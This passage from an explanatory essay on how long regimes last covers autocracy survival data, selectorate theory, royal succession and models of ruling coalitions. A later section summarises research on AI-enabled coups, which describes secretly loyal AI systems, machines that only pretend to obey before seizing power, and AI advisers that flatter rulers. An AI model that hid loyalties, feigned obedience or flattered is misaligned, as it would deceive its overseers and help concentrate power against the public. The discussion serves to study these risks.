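| Communist | 20.3 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Personalist | 12.5 | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Electoral autocracy | 11.1 | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Other one-party | 8.4 | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| Military | 8.4 | 26.7% | 4.1% |

If the risks in the third column stayed constant, half of the monarchies would fall within about 19 years and half of the military regimes within just over two years.

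The average durations probably overstate how long a typical regime lasts, because they seem to count each regime once for every year it appears in the data. A regime that appears for 40 years would count 40 times, and one that appears for two years would count twice. Kailitz and Stockemer report the number of country-years for each type, and weighting the six averages by those numbers gives almost exactly their overall average.

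The yearly risks depend heavily on the decade. Autocracies fell unusually often in the 1990s. By the model's estimates, moving the same imaginary country to the 2000s would roughly halve the odds of a fall, cutting the yearly risk for military regimes from 27 percent to about 15. Geddes and colleagues found a similar rate for the whole period after 1946, when about 13 percent of military regimes failed each year, compared with 2 percent of monarchies. Both studies found monarchies less likely to fall than military regimes, though their numbers differ.

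The order changes in the last column of the table. When the model includes legislatures and repression, military and personalist regimes look safer than ordinary one-party states. This does not prove that juntas are durable.

 Military rulers often close the legislature, so the model is partly estimating the risk for a kind of junta that seldom exists. This version also covers only the years since the 1970s. In the table of results, regimes with elected legislatures fall less often and more repressive regimes fall more often. (The article's text describes legislatures as shortening a regime's life, but the coefficient has the opposite sign.)

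### Ruling parties or united elites

In 1999 Geddes argued that ruling parties make autocracies last. Rival factions within a party gain more from sharing office than from fighting over it, and the party gives ambitious people a career they might otherwise seek in opposition. Kailitz and Stockemer object that, by this reasoning, all one-party regimes should be durable, but in their main model non-communist one-party regimes have almost three times the yearly risk of ending that communist ones do.

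Kailitz and Stockemer argue that a regime lasts if its elite is small and would lose its position along with the regime. Aristocrats owe their privileges to birth, and communist officials owe theirs to the party's monopoly, so both groups have reason to defend the regime in a crisis even if they no longer believe in it. Army officers have less reason to defend a regime because they can return to their barracks when it ends. A united junta may even end its own regime by handing power back to civilians as promised, as they think happened in Turkey and Honduras.

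In a later conference paper, *The Ideocratic Trap*, Kailitz adds that officials who took part in purges or forced collectivisation expect any new government to treat those acts as crimes. Party commissars inside the army also make a coup hard to organise. Kailitz argues that these ties to the regime were strong in China, Vietnam and Cuba, where communists won power through long revolutions, and weak in the Eastern European countries where the Soviet Union installed them.

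The evidence that communist regimes outlasted other party regimes is better than the evidence for why. Kailitz and Stockemer used regime type as a stand-in for elite unity, which they did not measure. They also tested Geddes's theory with categories that differ from hers. For example, they class Mexico's long-ruling party as an electoral autocracy, while Geddes and colleagues class it as a dominant-party regime. The two explanations also overlap, because a party can keep an elite united.

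Another possible explanation is Soviet support, which would also explain why so many communist regimes fell together. Geddes and colleagues count 16 communist countries in 1988. Within a few years, five had ceased to exist, five had become democracies, Afghanistan had fallen to warlords, and five remained under their old regimes. A study that stopped in 1988 would have made communist rule look far more permanent.

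### Half-lives since 1800

Data from the nineteenth century include many more monarchies and early democracies. Márquez (2012), in an exploratory blog post titled *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes*, used Polity's records of how countries chose their chief executives between 1800 and 2010. Hereditary monarchies whose monarchs really governed had a half-life of about 32 years (based on 65 episodes in 40 countries), compared with about 17 years for competitive elections. Regimes in which a small elite picked the leader, such as communist states, did about as well as elections at first but broke down faster later. The survival rates of monarchies and elections converged over time, so monarchy's advantage was mostly in the early decades.

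Márquez also found a half-life of 23 years for all non-democracies taken together. Those 23 years can include several regimes, so the figure does not show that the typical autocratic regime outlasted the typical democracy. Of the individual ways of choosing a leader, only hereditary monarchy clearly outlasted competitive elections.

A newer estimate gives much longer lifespans. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) used Polity scores from 1800 to 2018 to estimate how likely a country was to move from one score to another in the next year. Klimm then simulated 100,000 countries that began as full democracies. Half became autocracies, defined as a score below zero, within 244 years. When the simulated countries began as full autocracies instead, half became democracies within 69 years.

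Klimm started with countries at the top of the scale, whereas Márquez included every country with competitive elections, however new or weak. A full democracy in Klimm's simulation can also drop from +10 to +3 without being counted as ended. The definition matters as much for autocracies. A full autocracy has a 97.5 percent chance of keeping the same score next year, which gives a half-life of about 27 years at that score. The half-life is 69 years if measured until it becomes a democracy.

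The 244-year figure is a projection, since it is longer than the period the data cover. It assumes that the average rates of change over two centuries will continue, and that a country's chances of changing depend only on its present score, not on how long it has had that score. On the same assumptions, the world would eventually settle at about 46 percent full democracies and 28 percent autocracies, with individual countries still moving between them.

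### Why half-democratic regimes break down

Polybius thought that combining forms of government would make a state last longer. At first sight, modern data show the reverse. Djuve and colleagues compared the yearly risk of breakdown with an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. Their main model for 1789 to 2014 uses 16,435 country-years and controls for income, growth, population, region, year and the regime's age. If d is a country's score on the index, democracy contributes this amount to the logarithm of the odds of breakdown:

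5.007d − 8.198d²

The risk is highest where the slope of this curve is zero:

5.007 − (2 × 8.198)d = 0, so d ≈ 0.31

The three other versions of the model put the peak between 0.32 and 0.34. At 0.31, the odds of breakdown are about twice those of a full autocracy, which scores zero. They fall back to the autocracy's level at about 0.61, and at 0.9 they are about an eighth of it. The most fragile regimes are therefore about a third of the way up the scale, and strong democracies are the safest. The exact position of the peak is less certain than these figures imply, because the model assumes that the data follow a simple curve.

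Partly democratic regimes might break down more often for reasons unrelated to their institutions, as Nygård and Knutsen initially suspected in *Institutional Characteristics and Regime Survival* (2015). Rulers often introduce democratic reforms when they are already in trouble. In 1991 Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, faced unrest and army mutinies, so he legalised other parties and promised free elections. He reversed the reforms a couple of years later, once he had regained the army's support. Similarly, Friedrich Wilhelm IV of Prussia allowed an elected assembly after riots in Berlin in 1848, then dissolved it within eight months.

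Nygård and Knutsen found that earlier unrest did not explain why partly democratic regimes are short-lived. Nor did other features these regimes tend to share, such as the lack of a dominant party or a hereditary successor. They also checked for a measurement problem. A country at either end of a democracy index can be recorded as moving in only one direction, so it may look more stable than it is. This affected 1,077 of their 7,018 yearly observations, but it did not explain the result either. They concluded that partly democratic regimes really are less durable.

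They also found that, once they accounted for how democratic a country was, the finer categories of autocracy often had similar lifespans. This weakens any explanation of durability that relies on those categories, including the ruling-party and elite-unity theories.

One common explanation is that a partly democratic government cannot repress its opponents as thoroughly as a dictatorship can, and does not give them the fair chance of winning power that a democracy does. Gates, Hegre and colleagues proposed in *Institutional Inconsistency and Political Instability* (2006) that full democracies and full autocracies last because the political elite in each benefits from keeping its institutions as they are.

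None of this refutes the theory of the mixed constitution, because a democracy index does not measure what Polybius had in mind. A dictator who permits an unfair election and a few independent newspapers may score about 0.31 even if no other part of the government can stop him. Gates and colleagues include limits on executive power in their definition of democracy, so governments with strong checks belong at the durable end of their scale.

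Márquez's data include a few regimes closer to a true mixture, in which a monarch kept some real power but no longer controlled the legislature, as in Belgium in the late nineteenth century and Nepal in the 1980s and 1990s. These regimes had short half-lives, which Márquez attributes to a struggle that ended in either an elected government or a stronger monarchy. This fits Bodin's view, but there are too few cases to settle his disagreement with Polybius.

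Intermediate regimes may also have become fragile only fairly recently. When Djuve and colleagues divided their data by period, they found no statistically significant peak in the middle of the scale before 1913. Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, reached a compatible result by a different method. They placed each country on a map of political characteristics and measured how long it took to move a set distance away. Between 1900 and 1930, countries stayed put for a long time in both a democratic area and a hybrid area, which included monarchies such as Japan and Hungary and colonies such as South Africa. By the middle of the century, as monarchies and empires fell, a stable autocratic area had replaced the stable hybrid one. Only the democratic area remained stable from 1900 to 2020. Some of the early hybrids may have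 owed their stability to an imperial power rather than to their own institutions.

### Income and growth

Regimes of all kinds have broken down more often in poor countries and after bad economic years. In the main model of Djuve and colleagues, doubling income per person goes with odds of breakdown about 12 percent lower. The estimate becomes less certain when they compare each country only with itself at other times, so part of the effect may come from lasting differences between rich and poor countries. (Why rich democracies in particular survive is a separate question.)

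Income and growth predict some types of breakdown better than others. Low income strongly predicts that a regime will fall to a popular uprising, and a doubling of income is associated with about 37 percent lower odds of such a fall. Income does not clearly predict coups. Slow growth raises the risk of both coups and uprisings, perhaps because a government in a slump has less money for its supporters and because a crisis gives opponents a signal to act together. Neither income nor growth clearly predicts reforms that change a regime from within.

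Among autocracies alone, Kailitz and Stockemer also found that richer regimes fell less often, but found no clear effect of growth. Geddes and colleagues point out that some earlier research underestimated the danger of economic crises to dictators because it counted only transitions to democracy, so it would have missed cases where a slump led to one junta replacing another.

### Unfinished spells, survivors and periods

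If a regime was still in power when the records stopped, its full lifespan is unknown and can't be included in an average. Suppose we track ten regimes from their start. Two fall in year 5, the records for three others end in year 10 with those regimes still in power, and one of the remaining five falls in year 12. The three regimes known to have fallen lasted just over seven years on average, but eight of the ten lasted longer than that.

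Survival analysis uses the unfinished cases for as long as they can be observed. In the example, eight of ten regimes survive year 5, and four of the five still under observation survive year 12. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 gives an estimated 64 percent survival after 12 years. Márquez used this method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Uhlig and colleagues instead left out countries that never moved far enough to count as having changed. This makes stable areas look less stable than they are, probably most of all for democracies such as Switzerland, which stayed in the democratic area throughout.

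Starting dates cause a similar problem. The ruling monarchies in data that begin in 1946 had already survived two world wars and the revolutions that removed the Russian, German, Austrian and Chinese emperors. Their low risk of collapse since then is therefore weak evidence of how long a newly founded monarchy would last. Kailitz and Stockemer think it is now hardly possible to found a new ruling monarchy or communist regime.

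Some periods have been dangerous for almost every form. About a fifth of all regimes broke down in 1848, and nearly as many in the years just after each world war. Between 1880 and the First World War, only 1 to 5 percent broke down each year. Djuve and colleagues identify two long periods of frequent breakdown, from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, each followed by a calmer one. Unless researchers allow for this difference, a form that was common in a calm period will look more durable than one that was common when breakdowns were frequent.

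Averages are also unreliable because a few very long spells dominate them, so the median is a safer guide. Uhlig and colleagues found that roughly 1/t of spells without much institutional change last longer than t years. About half last more than two years, a tenth more than ten and a hundredth more than a century. The average does not settle on a stable value as researchers collect more data, because they eventually find another extremely long spell.

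### Do governments become safer with age?

Modern regimes are usually most fragile when they are young. Governments may become stronger as people get used to them, but the same pattern would appear if weaker regimes simply fell first. If half of all new regimes had a 20 percent chance of falling each year and the other half had a 2 percent chance, 11 percent of the whole group would fall in the first year. After ten years most of the weaker regimes would be gone, and the yearly risk for the remaining group would be only about 4 percent, even though no individual regime's risk had changed.

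Premodern states seem to have followed a different pattern. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, applied survival analysis to hundreds of them and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023). Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or institutions that extract wealth for the elite could weaken states over time. Plato and Aristotle also blamed inequality, but the survival analysis does not show which of these causes was at work.

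States and regimes are different things, and records of when states ended mix several kinds of event. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the main database behind the study. Some of the endings it records are complete collapses. Others are changes in the form of government, such as Rome's change from republic to empire, or the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another. The database leaves out city-states. It also leaves out Venice and the Papal States because their statehood or dates were too uncertain. It therefore provides little evidence on some of Europe's longest-lived oligarchies and elective monarchies.

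Kemp reports that an earlier study of 42 ancient empires, by Samuel Arbesman, found that the risk of ending did not change with age, so an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The newer study's result is more credible because it covers many more cases. It also found that risk rose with age even though the early loss of weak states should have lowered it.

But the database may be missing many states that lasted only a short time. To be included, a state needed institutions that could work without a charismatic ruler, which a conqueror's short-lived kingdom would often have lacked. Small states that lasted only a few years are also less likely to have left records. If many of these are missing, the risk in the first decades was higher than it appears, and some of the apparent ageing comes from how historians select cases.

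## What keeps one ruler in power, and could AI replace the ruler's supporters?

Hereditary monarchies have outlasted most other autocracies, while personalist regimes have been less durable. Both kinds of ruler need other people to fight, collect taxes and carry out orders, and those people are the best placed to remove the ruler. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's figures on autocracies between 1946 and 2008. Most departures from office in that period were unconstitutional, and members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional ones.

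### Why a small group of supporters stays loyal

Selectorate theory explains insiders' loyalty by what they would lose if the ruler fell. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, distinguish the winning coalition, the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power, from the selectorate, everyone who could join a winning coalition. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it was close to the whole electorate, since almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to the top. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also let every adult vote, but his winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and his kinsmen.

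A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as money, jobs and permission to take bribes, which only the coalition receives. He can also provide public goods, such as security and schools, which benefit everyone. A rival can offer the supporters more, but he can't guarantee that he will still need them once he is in power. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Applications* give a supporter's chance of a place in the next coalition as W/S, where W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate.

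Suppose a ruler divides spoils, R, worth 100 a year equally among his supporters, and the selectorate has 1,000 members. The table compares a coalition of 10 with a coalition of 500.

| | W = 10 | W = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each supporter's share (R/W) | 10 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a place under a random successor (W/S) | 1% | 50% |
| Expected share under that successor (R/S) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss if the ruler falls | 9.9 | 0.1 |

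The small coalition is more loyal because its members would lose a larger share of their income under a successor. Members of either coalition could expect to receive 0.1 on average from the successor, which means a loss of 99 percent for a member of the small coalition and only half for a member of the large one.

The ruler can take advantage of this loyalty by paying less. Suppose a rival offers to hand out the whole 100 in his first year and then pay the same as the present ruler. Suppose also that supporters value a payment next year at a fraction δ of the same payment now. If the ruler pays each supporter p a year, staying loyal is worth p/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth R/W immediately, plus a W/S chance of receiving p in every later year. Setting the two equal gives the least that the ruler can safely spend on the whole coalition:

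Wp = R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

If δ is 0.9, the ruler spends about 10 of his 100 on a coalition of 10, or about 18 on a coalition of 500, and keeps the rest.

This simplified version leaves out public goods, which become a better use of the ruler's money as the coalition grows. A ruler with 500 supporters can give each of them at most 0.2 in cash, so he may do better to build a hospital that each of them values at more than 0.2.

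the same pattern appears within one country: districts with small coalitions got more private goods, such as maize vouchers, and districts with large ones got better access to health care.

A small coalition is loyal only if its members are easy to replace. In a junta with a coalition of 10 drawn from a selectorate of 20, a supporter has an even chance of a place under the next ruler, so he would keep half his income on average. A ruler who wants to stay in office should therefore combine a small coalition with a large selectorate, for example by giving everyone a vote and rigging the elections.

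The assumption of a random successor is a weak point. Real plotters know who helped them, and an officer the new ruler will still need can expect to keep his place. In a talk published as Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith described a version of the theory that allows for personal ties. In this version, a ruler learns over time which supporters are reliable and drops the others. Those who remain expect to stay, so they accept less, and the risk of a coup or revolution falls.

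The records of leaders' tenure fit part of the theory. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that nearly half of democratic leaders left office within about a year, compared with a third of autocrats. A quarter of autocrats lasted more than eight years, but almost no democratic leaders did. The theory also predicts that corruption helps a ruler with a small coalition. Such rulers had a 10 percent chance of lasting 19 years where black markets in currency flourished, but a 10 percent chance of lasting only 13.5 years where the country had peace and fast growth. However, half of the rulers with peace and growth lasted five years, while half of those with black markets lasted only four. Corruption seems to help only those who survive the early years. The researchers called their measures of coalition size "crude and primitive", so these figures test the theory only loosely.

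### The problem of the heir

Supporters stay loyal partly because they expect to be paid in future, and a dying ruler cannot promise that. If he has no heir, his supporters have to prepare for a struggle after his death, and some may strike first. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that naming an heir creates a different danger, because the heir gains from the ruler's death and could probably kill him and go unpunished. Hobbes wanted sovereigns to be free to name their successors but did not solve this problem.

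Tullock thought primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, was a good compromise. Everyone knows who the next ruler will be, and a son is usually young enough to wait. A brother close to the ruler's age may never rule unless he acts soon.

Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted monarchs as deposed if domestic opponents murdered them or forced them to abdicate, or if they died in a civil war.

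| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign (years) | Average age gap to successor (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| Election, usually by nobles | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 15.3 |
| Eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 9.6 |

Secure kings may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture. To check, Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within each of the 12 states that changed their succession rule. The risk of deposition was still about 66 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. This is good evidence, although a state could have become stronger for other reasons around the time it changed its rule. They also counted a new succession law only if at least one heir had come to the throne under it and survived his first year, so laws that failed immediately are missing.

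Kings succeeded by their brothers were at least four times as likely to have lost the throne by force as kings succeeded by their sons. That comparison is less convincing, because a man who overthrows a king rarely hands the crown to the king's son.

Primogeniture could put a child or an incompetent adult on the throne, and states that used it seem to have been more vulnerable to foreign enemies for the first two or three centuries. In the long run they did better: of the 19 states that practised it throughout the period, ten were still independent at the end and foreign enemies had conquered only one. All 11 states that kept to election or inheritance by brothers lost their independence.

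Later work supports the main result. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* describes a study of 27 monarchies in which primogeniture was associated with fewer coups and fewer civil wars at succession. Such wars were a regular danger. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes a monarch's death as a time of instability that ended only when a new ruler took firm control.

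Most modern dictators have no accepted rule of succession. When personalist regimes have outlived their founders, power has often passed from father to son anyway, as with the Somozas in Nicaragua and the Duvaliers in Haiti.

### What frightened subjects hide

A ruler whom people fear also has trouble finding out what is happening. Otanes complained that kings listen to slanderers, and honest advisers have good reason to keep quiet. The more a ruler frightens people, the less he can tell whether they support him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

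Officials hide failures as well as opinions. In 1959 the Communist Party chief of Ryazan, a region near Moscow, promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat deliveries within a year. Local officials met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and by buying meat from other regions. Production then collapsed, and the party chief killed himself.

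AI could make a ruler less dependent on subordinates for accurate information. Satellite images can show how many cattle are in a field, whatever an official reports. Software can search messages and phone records for signs of opposition that informers have missed. An AI adviser has no career or family to protect, so it has less reason than a courtier to hide bad news.

It's harder to learn what people think, because frightened people write and act as if they were loyal. A model trained on their behaviour may also wrongly count them as loyal, and on a larger scale. AI advisers can also flatter, because developers train them partly on whether users like their answers. If a ruler punishes his engineers for answers he dislikes, they will probably train the system to give answers he likes.

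### How AI could remove the need for supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize a state with little human help. They identify three sources of danger.

One is a workforce of AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. Davidson and colleagues do not expect this by default, since many people will want military and government systems to obey the law. But a head of state is often the legal commander of the armed forces, and so has a plausible reason to demand that military systems obey him or her. In a war or an emergency, officials may also deploy systems before anyone has decided what those systems should do if the president and the courts disagree.

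AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while really serving someone else. Davidson and colleagues think a senior executive at an AI company would be best placed to arrange this. In 2025 it would have taken a lot of skilled work, and other employees would probably have noticed. If AI systems take over AI research, fewer people will be able to notice, and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next.

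The last danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A mild form of this already exists. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected organisations, which used it to repair their own systems. The aim was protective, but a private company decided who got access.

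These dangers could lead to a seizure of power in several ways, each of which removes a different human obstacle.

| Route | Whose refusal no longer matters |
| --- | --- |
| A leader gives orders to openly loyal military systems | Soldiers who would disobey an illegal order |
| Secretly loyal military systems act for an outsider | Soldiers and their commanders |
| Hackers take control of military systems | The people who normally operate them |
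| A company or official secretly builds a private force | Engineers and factory workers who would expose the plan |
| An elected leader removes checks from inside the government | Civil servants and election officials who would delay, leak or refuse |
| Officers stage an ordinary coup with AI help | Other officers, if false reports convince them that the coup has already succeeded |

After a coup, AI workers could also keep the economy running during a general strike.

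Davidson and colleagues support these routes with reasoning and invented scenarios, since nobody has carried out such a coup. Their historical evidence is about human soldiers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, because other units did not intervene. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. This suggests that human refusal protects governments, so losing it would matter. The first three routes also depend on armed forces first replacing many soldiers with autonomous machines.

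### Who is in the coalition when the soldiers are machines?

An AI soldier is not a member of a winning coalition in the usual sense, because it receives no spoils and loses nothing if the ruler falls. The ruler depends instead on the people who could stop it from obeying, including the engineers who update it, the staff who control access to it, and whoever supplies its chips and electricity. Some of these people may live in other countries.

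Such a coalition might not be loyal, even if it is tiny. Suppose five engineers are essential and only ten people in the country could do their jobs. With R still at 100, each engineer receives 20 and has a 50 percent chance of a place under the next ruler. A rival has to make up only half of an engineer's income, compared with 99 percent for the palace insider in the first example. A ruler who replaces a large army with a few irreplaceable specialists may therefore become less secure.

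The ruler's obvious response is to automate the specialists' work as well. If that succeeds, W falls to zero and selectorate theory no longer applies, because the ruler has no supporters left to reward. Davidson and colleagues point out that he could then replace the allies who helped him take power. An ally who foresaw this would have little reason to help, so the plotter would have to deceive his helpers or manage without them from the start.

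Automation would not solve the problem of succession. If the machines are set to obey a named successor as soon as the ruler dies, the successor no longer needs fellow conspirators and has even more to gain from murdering him. If the ruler names no one, whoever reaches the controls first could command the whole army. He could tell the machines to investigate his death before they accept a new commander, but he would have to trust their judgement because he would not be alive to correct a mistake.

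Scott Veitch, a legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Veitch says such states control people through fear of punishment and loyalty to a party or nation. An AI agent feels neither, and it can copy itself or move across borders, so the secret police cannot arrest it. Veitch adds that automation will leave many citizens without work and angry at the government.

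However, machines don't need to feel loyal to a ruler if engineers can train them to obey and switch them off when they don't. Veitch assumes that engineers cannot do this reliably, while the most dangerous forms of the coup argument depend on the assumption that they can. Davidson and colleagues also consider machines that only pretend to obey. A coup might then succeed at first, until the AI systems took power for themselves. So the security of an automated autocracy depends largely on how reliably people can control very capable AI.

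Veitch's point about unemployment is weaker on its own. People who lose their jobs have more reason to rebel, but they can no longer strike, and a ruler with automated police may not need their consent.

### What AI surveillance has done so far

Autocrats have so far used AI mostly to watch people, and most of the evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests. Places that had bought more later had fewer protests under conditions that usually encourage them, such as good weather. The companies that won these contracts then developed more software, including products for private customers.

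The study measured local protests rather than the survival of the regime, and its data end before the largest test of surveillance, in November 2022, when people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras. Police used phone data to trace some of them, but the government abandoned the lockdown policy within weeks. Surveillance did not prevent sudden protests in many places at once, though it may have made a second round harder to organise. In a later paper, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import this technology from China, especially in years of unrest at home.

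Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six such systems used by governments, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They expected the features that enable repression to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both. Governments combined personal records that agencies had collected for other purposes, and rules against misuse were weak. In some cases, staff who were supposed to check the system's output did not do so properly.

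That last finding matters for the argument about refusal because an official who approves whatever the computer recommends no longer acts as a check, even though he still has his job. But none of this research shows that AI has replaced an autocrat's coalition or lengthened his rule. The systems in use still need police officers to make arrests, so for now they help a ruler's supporters do their work.

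### Would a secure ruler become kinder?

Seth Herd argues that a ruler who no longer needed supporters might treat people better, in *How risky would it be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people?*, a debate on the internet forum LessWrong. He says past rulers were often cruel because they feared being overthrown and killed, or because they wanted wealth that only other people's labour could produce. A ruler with obedient superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would have neither motive. Herd thinks most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and such a ruler could make everyone's life better just by telling the AI to do it.

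Otanes took the opposite view, that supreme power would corrupt even the best of men. He blamed pride and envy, and neither would disappear if the king were safe. Polybius likewise thought that the worst rulers were heirs who had always lived in safety and plenty.

The career of Leopold II, king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, gives some support to both sides. In Belgium he depended on an elected government, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues credit him with supporting wider voting rights, public works and laws to protect women and children. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he needed only a small armed force. His agents used slave labour to collect ivory and rubber, and beat, maimed or killed people who missed their quotas. As many as 10 million people may have died. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that Leopold's rule in the Congo showed what he was really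 like, because he could choose how to rule there.

Herd could fairly object that Leopold was cruel because he wanted rubber, which machines could now collect, so the Congo may not predict how a ruler with AI would behave. But Leopold was already rich and safe in Belgium, and this did not make him generous to people who had no power over him.

Data on other leaders also support Otanes. In the Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita reported that the longer leaders stay in office, the less likely they are to face coups and revolutions. They also provide fewer public goods, restrict the press more and use more torture. If security made rulers kinder, we would expect the opposite. The comparison is imperfect, because torture may help keep these leaders safe, and none of them has been as secure as the ruler Herd imagines.

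Other participants in the LessWrong debate doubted that comfort improves people. One argued that moral progress usually comes from hardship, and that a ruler who had every pleasure might never try to become better. Another pointed out that physically safe people still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might control culture to protect his reputation. Herd accepted that social pressure would remain, but thought it far milder than the fear of being tortured after a coup.

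Even if Herd is right about most people, his argument may not apply to rulers because, as he acknowledges, malevolent people are more common in positions of power than in the general population. He also says that his argument does not make him want anyone to build an obedient superintelligence.

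## What holds rule by a few together, and could AI companies become such a group?

A ruler has to share power with his supporters for as long as they can remove him. If they can also overrule him, the country is under rule by a few. The members of such a group must stop any one of them from taking all the power, and no higher court or police force can help them. Darius thought such groups would always fail. Many juntas have failed within a few years, but the nobles of Venice governed their city for five centuries. AI companies would face the same problem if they gained political power.

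### How one member takes over

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik studied autocrats who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by any means other than natural death or a constitutional procedure. Of the 303 whose fall he could establish the cause of, insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Svolik counted soldiers and officials as insiders along with the dictator's closest partners, so the share of leaders removed by their own ruling group was lower than 68 percent.

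Uprisings have become more common since the Cold War. Researchers who extended Svolik's data to 2012 report in SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* that the share of autocrats ousted by revolts rose from 4 percent to 12 percent, while coups declined. One likely reason is that fewer autocracies are military regimes. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* notes that military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10 percent later.

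Svolik argues that a leader's partners can punish him only by rebelling. Because a rebellion might fail, they may tolerate a small encroachment, such as the dismissal of one minister. Each encroachment makes the leader stronger and the next rebellion riskier. Most leaders gain little power this way, but a few, like Stalin, start as first among equals and gain so much that their partners can no longer threaten them. Insiders seldom remove such men. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein and an uprising ended Muammar Gaddafi's rule.

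Ruling councils can make this less likely. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that bodies such as politburos and parliaments make a dictatorship more stable. Members who meet regularly under fixed rules can compare what they know, and they can all see when the leader breaks a rule. This prevents both needless coups based on rumour and quiet takeovers by the leader. But Svolik thinks a council restrains a leader only if its members could remove him. In China, term limits and collective leadership restrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but similar bodies had not restrained Mao Zedong. Xi Jinping's rule gives Svolik's point more support. China abolished the term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi has stayed in power beyond the ten years that Hu served.

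Kaire (2024) argues that when members of a ruling group have conflicting interests, they can be unable to agree on when or how to challenge a dictator, however much power he shares with them. Each member also has a reason to let others take the risk.

### Why a leader needs people who can depose him

A leader may gain from being removable. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows this with a model of an island whose ruler collects an income of 90 a year. Challengers arrive at random, once every five years on average, and the ruler needs captains to fight them. Each battle costs a captain 5, and everyone discounts future income at 5 percent a year. A leader with n captains defeats a rival with m captains with this probability:

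p = n^1.5 / (n^1.5 + m^1.5)

The least a captain will accept per year is the cost of a battle times the sum of the discount rate and the yearly rate of challenges, divided by the chance of winning:

pay = 5 × (0.05 + 0.2) / p

If each side has 30 captains, p is one half and each captain must get 2.5 a year. The ruler pays out 75 and keeps 15. Once he has won, he will be tempted to keep all 90. The table gives the present value of his income under each choice.

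| What the ruler does after winning | Value to him |
| --- | --- |
| Pays his captains as promised | 15 / (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 100 |
| Cheats, and the captains desert him when the next challenger arrives | 90 / 0.25 = 360 |
| Cheats, and the captains depose him at once | 0 |

If the captains can only desert a ruler who cheats them, he does better by cheating. They can work this out beforehand, so none of them will join him. If they can depose him, he does better by paying them, so they can trust his promise enough to join him. A leader therefore has to give up absolute power and accept this threat to raise an army.

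The captains must also hear how the leader treats each of them. A leader who deals with each captain separately can cheat one without alarming the rest. Myerson thinks an important function of a royal court is to keep the captains informed in this way, since even an unexplained absence from court can warn the others.

Myerson then supposes that the captains share the income equally and have no leader. A monarch can recruit an extra captain for the lowest pay the captain will accept, but oligarchs must give a newcomer a full share, so they recruit fewer. In the example, competing monarchs settle on 30 captains each and competing oligarchies on 18. Oligarchs facing a monarch with 30 captains would choose a group of 22, which gives them about a 39 percent chance of winning under the formula. If challenges come less than once in 20 years, oligarchs always prefer a group smaller than their rivals',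 and the equilibrium number of captains in the model falls to zero.

Real oligarchs rarely share equally, so the numbers are only illustrative. But even when shares are unequal, a group that feels safe has little reason to admit new members.

### Venice

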